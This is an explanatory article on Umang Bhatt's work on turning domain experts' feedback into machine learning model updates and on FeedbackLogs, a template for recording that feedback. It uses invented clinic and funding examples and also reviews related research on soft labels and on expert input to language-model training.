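# Umang Bhatt on turning expert feedback into model updates, and on FeedbackLogs

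## Why experts' knowledge often fails to reach a model

Umang Bhatt is a machine learning researcher and an Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge. He earned his doctorate there under Adrian Weller, and has held posts at New York University's Center for Data Science and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. His staff page, *Umang Bhatt*, at Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) also lists a research fellowship at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large technology companies, civil society groups and universities.

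Hospitals, courts and banks use machine learning models, which are programs that learn from examples to make predictions. Doctors, lawyers and loan officers know a great deal that the examples leave out, but they seldom know how to change a model, and the engineers who can change it seldom know medicine or law. Bhatt co-wrote two papers on this problem. In *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) review and classify the ways to turn an expert's remark into a change in a model. In *FeedbackLogs*, Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023) propose a running record of whom the engineers asked, what they heard and what they did about it.

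Three terms for people recur in the work on expert feedback and on FeedbackLogs. A practitioner is someone who builds or maintains a model, such as an engineer, a data scientist or a user researcher. A domain expert knows the field where the model is used and need not know any machine learning. Doctors and lawyers are the usual examples, though Chen and colleagues also count social workers and elected officials. A stakeholder is anyone who interacts with the model or is affected by it, including domain experts, end users and regulators. A radiologist who reads scans with a model's help is therefore both a domain expert and a stakeholder, while the patient is normally just a stakeholder.

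### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

The question of how experts might change a model grew out of earlier work on explaining models to people. In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, such as which symptoms counted most towards a diagnosis or how much more income an applicant would have needed to get a loan. By the late 2010s researchers had published many methods for producing them, and they usually argued that explanations would make models transparent to the people affected by the results.

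Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) checked whether this was happening in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. The study, presented at a conference in January 2020, draws on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs, a company that makes explanation software, led about twenty of the interviews, each an hour long. It asked data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations what they would want from such explanations. The paper relies mostly on the other interviews, which lasted between thirty minutes and two hours and covered about thirty people at some twenty organisations. Around a third of these people were executives, about half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had consulted for industry.

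Most of the explanations in use went to engineers, who wanted them to help find faults in their own models. Of the eight deployments in the paper's table, five gave explanations to engineers, and the other three gave them to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None of the eight gave an explanation to the person whose loan or post was at stake. In their conference slides, Bhatt and colleagues called the consumers "almost exclusively" engineers, which slightly overstates what their table shows.

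The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Some kinds took too long to compute while a user waited, and some risked revealing private data. Explanations also tended to conflict with what domain experts believed, partly because the models had learned spurious correlations (patterns in the data with no cause behind them). One company found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, since people who smile also raise their cheeks. An engineer can catch that mistake without help, but a similar one in a credit or diagnostic model may be visible only to someone who knows lending or medicine.

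These findings are now old, and the sample did not represent industry as a whole, since most of the organisations in the larger group of interviews belonged to the Partnership on AI. The study also reports tendencies more often than counts, so it is better evidence of why explanations stopped where they did than of how often they did.

Near the end of the paper, Bhatt and colleagues draw a distinction that matters for the later papers. They advised organisations to settle in advance what a reader would do with an explanation. The reader might only look at it, as a check or a justification, or the organisation might use it to collect the reader's views on how the model should change, which the paper calls "dynamic model updates". Organisations in the study already relied on experts' judgement to decide whether an explanation was good, but they mostly lacked a way to carry that judgement back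 into the model.

The gap was plainer at a follow-up workshop, described in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020). The one-day event brought together 33 people from five countries: fifteen machine learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. One participant described an organisation where language models confused Paris Hilton, Hilton hotels and the city of Paris, and data scientists had no procedure for exposing and correcting the confusion. Another pointed out that front-line officials, such as those who check farmers' compliance, lose faith in a model if they cannot overrule it in a particular case. The organisers ended with two open questions: how to express a stakeholder's feedback mathematically, and how to then use it to update the model.

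These questions are less pressing when the feedback comes from a fellow engineer. As Chen and colleagues observe, technical people face few barriers in communicating with each other, so the practitioner may be able to act on the advice at once. A doctor's remark that a model "leans too much on age" may be true and useful, but a computer can't execute it. Somebody has to decide what the remark means for the model, and one needs to know roughly what training is to understand that person's options.

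### What training leaves open to change

The models here are trained by supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. The practitioner collects the examples, picks a formula for measuring how wrong a prediction is, and decides what sort of model to consider. A computer then searches models of that sort for the one with the smallest total error on the examples.

In the preprint of the review, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) write this as

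$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta \in \Theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, a collection of pairs, each with an input $x$ and the correct answer $y$. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the parameter space, $\Theta$, is the set of all models from which training may choose. The loss function, $\mathcal{L}$, gives the error of model $\theta$ on one example. The formula adds up the loss over the whole dataset, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the member of $\Theta$ with the smallest total.

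An invented clinic shows the parts at work. It wants to forecast each patient's asthma attacks from the previous year's number, and it has three records:

| Patient | Attacks last year ($x$) | Attacks this year ($y$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 2 | 4 |

The model multiplies last year's number by a single parameter $\theta$, and the loss is the squared difference between forecast and truth. With $\theta = 1$ the forecasts are 1, 1 and 2, the errors are 2, 0 and 2, and the total loss is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. With $\theta = 3$ the total is also 8. The loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$, where the forecasts are 2, 2 and 4 and the total is 2. Training therefore returns a model that doubles last year's count.

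Now a doctor looks at it and objects that doubling is wrong. What the practitioner should do depends on the doctor's reason.

Suppose Ann's three attacks this year were panic attacks that a colleague had recorded as asthma. Then the error is in the dataset. The practitioner changes Ann's 3 to a 0, retrains the model and gets $\theta = 1.5$.

Or suppose the doctor worries about forecasts that are too low, because a patient who gets no warning may end up in hospital. In that case the records are fine, but the loss function doesn't match the clinic's priorities. If the practitioner weights underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates, the minimum moves up to $\theta = 2.25$.

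The doctor might also say that this was a freak year for pollen and that no sensible forecast exceeds 1.5 times last year's count. The practitioner can then shrink the parameter space to values of $\theta$ up to 1.5, without changing the data or the loss. The total loss falls as $\theta$ rises towards 2, so training returns the upper limit of 1.5.

Chen and colleagues classify feedback by whether it enters through the dataset, the loss function or the parameter space. They also distinguish two levels of feedback, general remarks and judgements about particular cases, which gives six kinds of update.

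In the clinic example, correcting Ann's record and capping the multiplier produce exactly the same model. A newcomer who sees the 1.5 cannot tell which was done. The difference matters when next year's figures come in, because the correction should stand but the cap may no longer be justified. A model's parameters do not record the reasons behind them, so however the feedback is classified, someone must write those reasons down.

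The review leaves out reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and unsupervised learning, where the examples come without answers. It covers only feedback on an existing model, though experts often help before training starts. An expert may also conclude that nobody should use a model for the task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback can be valuable but exclude it, because no change to data, loss or parameters would address it.

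### Documents and audits

Practitioners already had several kinds of document to fill in. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapted the datasheet from the electronics industry to describe why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains and which uses suit it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- or two-page record of a trained model's intended uses and measured performance, with the performance figures broken down by characteristics such as age, sex or skin type. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a declaration in which the supplier of an AI service sets out the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance for customers to examine.

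Barker and colleagues object that such documents are static, because they describe a model's pipeline (everything from data collection to everyday use) at one moment, whereas practitioners develop a model over many rounds of consultation and revision. The objection is fair but a little broad. The model card template has a place to explain how the current version differs from earlier ones, so a careful team could document a model's changes in a series of cards. The template also includes a contact address for comments, but it has no section for the comments received or what the team did with them.

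In practice, model cards also fall well short of their templates. They vary greatly in quality, and their sections on evaluation and limitations are often missing or incomplete, according to a large 2024 survey by Liang and colleagues, summarised in *MetaGAI* (2026). Any proposal for another document has to account for these problems.

The readers Barker and colleagues have in mind include auditors. An audit is an independent check on whether a product and the process behind it meet a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own policy. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) distinguish external from internal auditors. External auditors' independence makes them credible, but they can usually only query the finished system and study its outputs, because companies guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Internal auditors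 are employees who can see that data and those models, and they can step in before launch, when the company can still abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues use "accountability" to mean being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its possible effects. The accountability gap in their title arises because practitioners find it hard to spot harm in their own systems before release, and afterwards it can be impossible to trace a problem to its source. Barker and colleagues say that FeedbackLogs address this gap by tracking the reasons for decisions made in response to feedback. In the clinic, an auditor could use such a record to find out where the 1.5 came from, if the practitioner had written the entry truthfully.

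### The two papers and their authors

The review came first, as a preprint in May 2022, and was presented that summer at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICML's *Updatable Machine Learning* describes the workshop (UpML) as being about how to change a large model after deployment without retraining it from scratch. The workshop was more for discussion than for vetting papers, and UpML's *Call for Papers* (2022) promised a "lightweight review process" and no formal proceedings. The journal *Patterns* published the review on 14 July 2023. The journal version explains training in words, and the formulas are in the preprint.

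Valerie Chen, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Bhatt shared first authorship of the review and decided the order of their names by a coin flip. The other authors were Hoda Heidari, Adrian Weller and Ameet Talwalkar.

FeedbackLogs appeared as a preprint in July 2023 and was published the same year at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. Matthew Barker led the work, and Bhatt lists him as a former engineering master's student in his group. Emma Kallina is the second of nine authors. Chen and Bhatt are joint last authors who, according to the paper, contributed and advised equally, and a coin flip again decided their order. Weller and Talwalkar also co-wrote both papers. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the opinions in FeedbackLogs to Bhatt alone.

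In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2025 talk, Bhatt divides his research into transparency, collaboration and evaluation. FeedbackLogs come under "procedural transparency", his term for documentation and certification. He groups explanations and uncertainty estimates as "algorithmic" transparency. The review comes under collaboration between humans and AI, where expert feedback is one of the things exchanged. The division makes sense because a team could update a model from its doctors' feedback without recording it, or the reverse. The slides also repeat the earlier finding that explanations do not serve transparency within organisations, for which Bhatt still cites the interview study and the workshop paper of 2020.

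## From an expert's remark to a changed model

Chen and colleagues use "domain-level feedback" for general remarks about a model's behaviour and "observation-level feedback" for judgements about particular cases, such as the right label for one X-ray. The table gives one method from their review for each of the six kinds of model update.

| | Dataset update | Loss function update | Parameter-space update |
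|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain-level feedback** | The expert says a picture means the same when turned, and the practitioner adds rotated copies | The expert wants fairer results for a protected group, and the practitioner adds a penalty for unfair ones | The expert thinks the model gives one factor too much influence and edits its weight directly |
| **Observation-level feedback** | The expert labels the cases where the model is least certain | The expert says which pairs of people deserve the same treatment, and the practitioner penalises differences between them | The expert supplies a further fact about each case, and the model gains an input |

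At the asthma clinic, correcting Ann's record was an observation-level change to the dataset, while the extra weight on underestimates and the cap on the multiplier came from general remarks.

Most of the loss function updates share one form, which the preprint gives as

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the old loss and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty that grows when the model does what the expert objects to. The practitioner chooses $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty. For the fairness example, the preprint cites a penalty equal to one minus the average probability of a positive prediction, such as a granted loan, within the protected group. If that average is 0.3, the penalty is 0.7, and training can lower it by raising the predicted probabilities for the group.

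The journal version says that this penalty accounts for accuracy on the protected group. That is misleading, because the penalty depends only on the rate of positive predictions, not on whether they are correct. The penalty also doesn't include anyone outside the group, so a large $\lambda$ could overshoot equal treatment.

Parameter-space updates can shrink or enlarge the set of allowed models. When an expert edits the weights of a simple, transparent model by hand, the set shrinks to the edited model alone, and no retraining is needed. Adding a third feature to a dataset that had two enlarges the set, so training can choose from a larger family of models.

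### One remark, three models

Chen and colleagues imagine a public official who looks at a model for funding project proposals and says that the chance of funding should rise with population. They outline a dataset update, a loss function update and a parameter-space update that would each respond to this remark, but give no numbers. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Three districts have populations of 1, 2 and 3 units and funding scores of 3, 2 and 1. The straight line with the smallest squared error has a slope of −1, so the score falls by one point for each extra unit of population, and the official objects to this.

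The practitioner could look for missing data and find a fourth district with a population of 4 and a score of 4. With that point added, the slope becomes 0.2.

Or the practitioner could leave the data alone and penalise negative slopes. For a line of slope $b$ at its best height, the total squared error on the three districts is $2(b+1)^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared negative slope, training minimises

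$$2(b+1)^2 + \lambda b^2 \quad\text{and returns}\quad b = \frac{-2}{2+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 2$ the slope is −0.5, and at $\lambda = 18$ it is −0.1. It never reaches zero, because squaring a small violation makes its penalty very small. A penalty proportional to the slope itself would flatten the line completely at $\lambda = 4$.

The practitioner could also restrict the parameter space to lines with a slope of at least zero. Training then returns a flat line at a score of 2.

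| Update | Slope | Forecast at population 4 | Slope with ten copies of each original record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Add the point (4, 4) | 0.2 | 2.8 | −0.68 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 2$ | −0.5 | 1 | −0.91 |
| Require a slope of at least 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

One remark has produced three models with quite different forecasts. The flat line is right if the official meant that funding should not fall as population rises, but not if the official meant that it should go up, so the practitioner has to ask which was meant. The last column matters once the model is in use, because as records like the original three accumulate, one added district and a fixed penalty both lose their influence, while the restriction keeps its full force. The official needs that lasting effect if the remark stated a policy. If it was only a hunch about how funding works, the practitioner should probably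 let new data outweigh it.

### Three remarks from a lawyer

The preprint also applies the table to a hypothetical case in which a lawyer reviews a model that predicts whether someone will reoffend. The journal version omits these scenarios, which is a pity because they show where the table is hard to use.

The lawyer first complains that the dataset has too few people from a minority group. Chen and colleagues classify this as observation-level feedback and suggest collecting more records or, if that is too expensive, giving the existing ones more weight. But the lawyer has not mentioned any particular record. Elsewhere in the paper, they classify an expert's request to balance the dataset on a sensitive attribute as domain-level feedback. It is hard to see how the two remarks differ, so two practitioners could reasonably classify the lawyer's complaint differently.

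The confusion does little harm here because both rows lead to the dataset. Suppose the dataset has 900 people from the majority and 100 from the minority. Counting each minority record nine times gives the groups equal weight, but it also counts any error in those records nine times and adds no new information about the minority, so it may still not satisfy the lawyer.

Next, the lawyer says that a certain factor "usually has limited importance for predicting recidivism". This is domain-level feedback. The practitioner could generate data in which the factor has no correlation with reoffending, or penalise the model for changing its prediction when the factor changes. Applied to every case, either method would miss the exceptions implied by "usually", so the practitioner should ask about them before choosing a method.

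The third remark, "I have a general sense of what the model should not do," doesn't fit either row of the table yet. If the lawyer has time, Chen and colleagues suggest asking them about pairs of people and building a penalty from the answers. If not, and the model is simple enough, the lawyer could edit the model directly. Here the table works as a list of things to ask for, which may be its best use.

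The two versions of the review also describe the levels slightly differently. In the preprint, the practitioner may have to decide whether feedback *is* domain-level or observation-level, while the journal version refers to deciding which to *treat* it as. The later wording is more realistic, because the same knowledge can be given at either level. A radiologist who knows where a fracture usually appears could describe the region once for all scans or draw a box on each one.

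### Choosing an update

In their review, Chen and colleagues expect general remarks to require focus groups or workshops, whereas labels may come faster, for instance through large labelling platforms. Labels lose some of this advantage when only a specialist can supply them, and the researchers acknowledge that lawyers and regulators may not have time to label as much data as some models need. Observing experts at work can take less effort. For example, a data scientist might wait for radiologists to read more scans and then train the model on their decisions.

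Some updates are interchangeable. A practitioner can pursue an expert's fairness goal by choosing which records to sample or by adding a constraint to the loss. Sometimes the two are the same calculation. Training adds up the loss over all records, so including nine copies of a record has the same effect as multiplying its loss by nine. The review still classes reweighted data as a dataset update and error costs as a loss function update. When two updates produce the same model, the practitioner might as well choose the one that is easier to reverse if the expert's reason stops applying.

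It is also possible that no update will help. The journal version adds an argument that feedback is useful mainly when the expert cares about something beyond performance on familiar data, such as fairness, robustness or a model people can understand. Ordinary training already aims for good predictions on cases like those in the dataset, so an expert who wants only that has less to add. Chen and colleagues warn that late in training, extra labels for familiar cases and general remarks that the data already reflect may have no effect.

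This assumes plenty of accurate data. A hospital with only two hundred scans, or with many wrong diagnoses in its records, could gain a lot from a doctor who cares only about accuracy. How much each label can contribute then matters, and Bhatt has also worked on that.

### An experiment with richer labels

A soft label spreads probability over several categories, for example 70% truck and 20% automobile, while a hard label names only one. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and Weller collected soft labels for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Earlier researchers had made soft labels for CIFAR-10 by asking roughly 51 people per image for one hard label each and averaging the answers. Collins and colleagues instead asked roughly six people per image how uncertain they were.

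They recruited 248 online workers and showed them 1,000 images, most of which earlier annotators had disagreed on. Each worker named the most likely category and gave its probability, could add a second category with its own probability, and marked any that were definitely wrong. In the truck example, 10% is left over, so if the worker has ruled out six of the other eight categories, the remaining two get 5% each.

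The researchers then trained three kinds of image-recognition network, changing the labels on 900 of 7,000 training images. They tested the networks on 3,000 other images, using cross-entropy to measure how far the networks' probabilities were from those of human annotators (lower is better). The score was 2.03 with hard labels, 1.33 with the 51-person soft labels and 1.37 with the new ones. When the networks trained on one person's label at a time instead of the average, the 51-person labels scored 1.29 and the new ones 1.28. The researchers call the benefits of their labels in this second test substantial, but the confidence intervals overlap on this measure. A safer conclusion is that labels from six people worked about as well as labels from 51.

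A soft label took a median of 32 seconds and a hard one about 1.8, so six soft labels took roughly 192 seconds per image, against 92 for 51 hard ones. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of soft labels is unclear once time is counted. They also tried label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the hard label and spreads it evenly over the categories without any human help. On the 3,000 images, label smoothing did better than both sets of human labels on robustness to deliberately distorted images and on calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). It did worse on cross-entropy, and did not beat the new soft labels on a separate test of 100 mostly ambiguous images.

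A faster variant looks more promising. The researchers simulated workers who named only the two most likely categories, without probabilities. The cross-entropy was 1.30, and the estimated labeling time was 77 seconds per image, less than the 51 hard labels took. The estimate assumes that every answer takes equally long.

Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, offer a theoretical reason why so little detail might be enough. They treat a soft label as a mixture of the hard label and some extra information, and prove that the soft label's error has two separate parts. One part depends on how well the extra information divides probability among the categories the annotator did *not* choose, and the other depends only on the weight given to the chosen category. In their experiments on eight datasets, naming one or two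 likely alternatives and fixing the chosen category's weight at 0.9 beat both hard labels and label smoothing. A neural network supplied the alternatives, so the experiments do not show how well people would choose them. Still, a practitioner with a few minutes of a doctor's time might ask what else a scan could show before asking how sure the doctor is.

Other researchers have built on the method and tested its benefits. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) applies a similar scheme to text and adds a step to correct annotators' stated confidence. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people relabel two sets of digit images, with about six people per image. They measured the benefit of soft labels separately from that of correcting wrong labels, which earlier studies had not done. On a set of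 artificially ambiguous digits, corrections alone raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points for images on which the annotators agreed, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. The larger benefit of soft labels was better calibration on difficult images. Pavlovic and colleagues caution against assuming similar results in medical imaging or language.

### How much of the evidence involves experts

Collins and colleagues suggest that their approach could suit medicine and criminal justice, where annotators are scarce, but they tested it on crowdworkers. Much of the literature behind the table has the same weakness, since Chen and colleagues say that many of the methods they cite do not explicitly consider a domain expert. They gathered their sources by snowball sampling, following references from one paper to another, so the number of methods in a cell is weak evidence of how common or successful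 that kind of update is.

When machine learning researchers do involve experts, they tend to use them narrowly. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers and found that researchers often left "expert" undefined and mostly drew on textbook knowledge, for example by having experts label data. A practitioner can use the table to find a candidate method but will often have to check whether doctors or lawyers can provide the input it requires.

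### Experts and language models

The omission of reinforcement learning matters more now that developers use it to train language models. The model writes an answer, a person or another program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) surveys the human feedback that developers use, including numerical scores, rankings of alternative answers and written comments. Developers can use some of this feedback without reinforcement learning, for example by keeping the answers that people approved and training on them as ordinary examples.

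A well-documented case is OpenAI's work on conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the models' answers, and gave general guidance. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, revised the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour) and trained the model further. It released the updated model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

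Clinicians then compared more than 1,800 answers and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. That is encouraging, but the two models differed in many other ways, so the clinicians' advice does not explain the whole reduction. OpenAI also estimated that answers breaking its own guides fell by 65% to 80%, this time compared with an August version of GPT-5. It does not report how much each type of feedback contributed to the improvement.

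The table fits some of this work. An ideal answer to a particular prompt is observation-level feedback, and training on it is a dataset update. General guidance is domain-level feedback, although it may be turned into a written rule and then a set of graded answers before it affects training. Using ratings as rewards is closest to a loss function update, but the examples lack the right answers that the review's formula includes. OpenAI also widened access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. These are ecosystem updates, or changes to what surrounds a model, and the table has no column for them.

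Work on grading rubrics has also turned observation-level feedback into domain-level feedback. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) began *Health-SCORE* with criteria that physicians had written for individual conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. They used a computer to group similar criteria, had domain experts review the groups and ended with 29 general principles, such as staying faithful to the available evidence.

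During training, one language model selects the principles relevant to a question, and another model's answer gets a score on each: +1 for meeting a desirable criterion, −1 for showing an undesirable trait and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average score. An answer that meets two of three desirable criteria and shows one undesirable trait gets (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.25. Models trained this way performed about as well as models trained on the physicians' original criteria. Yang and colleagues can also put the principles directly into the prompt, which changes the model's answers but not the dataset, loss or parameters.

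Some developers now have language models write even the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) does this because human-written rubrics are scarce in medicine and science. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), models write the medical criteria and grade the answers, and two medical experts only assess a sample of the criteria. The grading can go wrong even when the criteria are sound. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high score to an answer that lacks the required information. For example, a doctor could require an answer to tell the patient to call an ambulance, and a model could get full marks without mentioning one.

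## How to keep a FeedbackLog

Somebody should note what changed and why, whether a doctor corrects a single label or helps write a rule for grading thousands of answers. A FeedbackLog does this in three parts. The practitioner describes the model in a starting point before consulting anyone, adds a record for each round of feedback, and closes with a final summary.

Barker and colleagues wanted the template to be complete, flexible and easy to use. A reader should be able to find out in detail what stakeholders said and what the practitioner did about it. A team should be able to start a log at any stage of a project, use it for any kind of feedback, and keep it with little extra work. Completeness and ease of use conflict, because writing up every alternative the practitioner considered takes time, and Barker and colleagues let each team decide how much detail is worth the work.

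### The template, filled in

A FeedbackLog's starting point covers data, models and metrics. The asthma clinic's model doubled each patient's attack count from last year until a doctor looked at it. In that example, the data are three patients' attack counts, the model is a multiplier of 2, and the metric is the total squared error, which is also 2.

The record begins with an elicitation section, which states whom the practitioner asked, why, and what that person saw. In this case, the practitioner asked the clinic's asthma doctor because the forecasts looked high, and showed her the three patients with their forecasts and actual attacks. The feedback section then gives her response, that Ann's three attacks this year were panic attacks. The next section, incorporation, is a table with a row for every update the practitioner considered.

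| Which? | Where? | When? | Why? | Effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Ann's count from 3 to 0 (chosen) | Dataset | Before training | The count was wrong | Multiplier 1.5, total error 3.5 |
| Cap the multiplier at 1.5 (rejected) | Parameter space | Before training | The doctor objected to one count, not to high multipliers | Multiplier 1.5, total error 3.5 |

"Where" is the part of the system that changes, and "when" is the stage of development, so a team that expects an audit should also record the date. Only the "why" column gives the reason for choosing between the two updates.

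When feedback changes the data used for measurement, the practitioner should fill in the effect column by scoring both the old and the new model on the new data. On the corrected data, the old model's total error is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 and the new model's is 3.5, so the correction reduced the error. The total of 2 recorded at the starting point is not comparable, because it was measured against Ann's false count.

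The record ends with a short, plain-language summary of the chosen update and its effect. The final summary uses the same headings as the starting point, now with the corrected count, the multiplier of 1.5 and the error of 3.5.

### Asking for feedback

Barker and colleagues recommend naming the people consulted, partly to credit them and partly so they can see whether anyone used their comments. A name can also expose someone, such as a nurse who criticises her own hospital's model. The practitioner should therefore get explicit consent from anyone a reader could identify and keep everyone else anonymous. If several people answer the same question, the practitioner may put their answers in one record or in several. One record is quicker, but it should still show where they disagreed.

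The wording of the question matters too. Chen and colleagues distinguish open-ended questions, which the expert may answer in any way, from forced-choice questions, where the expert picks or ranks options. Either kind can produce a general remark or a judgement about a particular case, as these questions for the clinic's doctor show.

| | General remark | Particular case |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended** | How should the forecast depend on last year's attacks? | Do any of these forecasts look wrong? |
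| **Forced-choice** | Should a forecast ever exceed 1.5 times last year's count? | Were Ann's attacks asthma or panic? |

An open-ended question leaves the expert to work out which parts of the model's behaviour matter and describe them in a usable way. The answer may be "I don't trust it", which is worth knowing but suggests no particular update. A forced-choice question gets a usable answer but takes more preparation, since the practitioner has to find the options, order them and decide how to present them. It also limits the expert to options the practitioner thought of, so a practitioner who had never thought of panic attacks would not have included them.

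The limit is tighter when the options are whole models. The practitioner might generate them by training several times from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, but the expert can choose only from the resulting models. It seems sensible to ask an open question first, then use forced choices to make the answer more precise. The practitioner should record the exact wording in the log so that a later reader can spot a leading question.

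The expert's answer also depends on what they see. Practitioners can show performance figures, explanations, individual predictions or the model's confidence, and each reveals some faults and hides others. A doctor who sees only the clinic's total error can't tell that Ann's count is wrong. Chen and colleagues think the best combination of information and question is an open problem that needs more user studies.

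### Changes around the model, and decisions not to act

Some feedback calls for an ecosystem update, and Barker and colleagues describe four kinds. Practitioners can change the documentation, for example by adding a measure to the model card after learning of an audit requirement. They can change the interface, perhaps to show users an explanation or a way to contest a decision. They can change the accountability structure by monitoring a risk a stakeholder has pointed out and deciding who must act if it appears. They can also change the deployment details, such as where people may use the model and how closely someone must supervise it.

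Suppose the clinic's doctor fears that patients with a low forecast will skip their check-ups. A warning beside the forecast might prevent this, but no multiplier will. Barker and colleagues also think changes to a language model's prompt are worth tracking, although these changes are hard to classify.

Bhatt and his coauthors advise practitioners to try updates one at a time where possible. If a team makes two changes together and the score rises, it can't tell whether both helped, and it may keep one that does nothing or does harm. Separate measurements also give the team evidence for rejecting an alternative.

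According to Barker and colleagues, the justification matters even more when the practitioner decides to change nothing. An update leaves traces in the code or the scores that may prompt somebody to ask about it later, but if the team makes no update and no log entry, there may be no trace of the feedback. A useful entry would list the updates the team considered, the effects it measured or expected, and its reasons for rejecting each update.

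### A log with real measurements

Barker and colleagues filled in one complete log themselves, using a hypothetical scenario in which a practitioner needs approval for a model that recognises vehicles. The accuracy figures are real measurements.

The practitioner starts with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 50 layers, and ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The practitioner has no metrics yet. In the first record, an external assessor supplies a set of difficult vehicle images and requires accuracy above 50% on them.

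The images come from the vehicle categories of ImageNet-A, a test set described by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs of objects and animals, discarded those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, and selected clear images from the rest by hand. The test set has 7,500 images in 200 categories, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of the images correctly. The log lists the new images as a dataset update, which is a little confusing because they are used only for testing and the model doesn't change.

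In the second record, a compliance team looks at the model's accuracy and some example predictions. It objects that 34% accuracy is too low and that the model is overconfident, which could cause serious accidents. The practitioner tries three updates in response.

ResNet-101 is a deeper network, with 44.6 million parameters instead of 25.6 million. *MEAL V2* (Shen and Savvides, 2020) trains a network to match the averaged probabilities of stronger networks instead of hard labels. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another and mixes the labels by area. If a piece of a taxi covers 30% of a picture of a bus, the label is 70% bus and 30% taxi.

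| Update | Where? | Reason in the log | Accuracy on the vehicle images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 34% |
| ResNet-101 | Parameter space | Identify complex features | 39% |
| MEAL V2 | Loss function | Soften labels | 47% |
| CutMix | Dataset | Make the background matter less | 48% |
| ResNet-101 with CutMix | Parameter space and dataset | No single update was enough | 55% |

Measuring each update separately shows that none reaches 50% alone, which justifies combining two of them. ResNet-101 adds 5 percentage points and CutMix adds 14, while the pair adds 21, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains.

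Updates do not always combine so well. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Yun and colleagues found that CutMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.28 points. When Shen and Savvides added CutMix to a ResNet-50 trained with MEAL V2, accuracy rose by only 0.31 points, from 80.67% to 80.98%. Only testing can show what a pair will do, and the log has no result for MEAL V2 with CutMix on the vehicle images. That pair might have passed with the smaller network, which could matter in a car with limited computing power. By Barker and colleagues' standard, the practitioner should have explained why they left it out.

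Other missing details make the figures hard to reproduce. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 2.17% accuracy for ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet-A and 7.3% with CutMix, compared with 34% and 48% in the log. The vehicle images may be easier, or the model may have had to choose between only a few categories. Readers can't tell because the log does not list the vehicle categories, the number of images or the scoring method.

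### An unmeasured complaint and a reused test

The compliance team made two complaints, but the practitioner measured only one. The log has no metric for overconfidence, and the final summary gives only an accuracy of 55%.

Accuracy can rise while overconfidence gets worse. Suppose the first model had an average confidence of 70% and the last one 95%. The gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown from 36 points to 40, and the last model would still have met the assessor's requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues had also measured calibration on ImageNet-A, so a suitable metric already existed.

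CutMix may have helped with the second complaint. Yun and colleagues tested whether a network's confidence could be used to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a network trained with CutMix rejected 69.0% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 26.3% for a network trained without it. They used a different network and different images, though, so while this result is a reason to measure the vehicle model's confidence, it can't replace that measurement.

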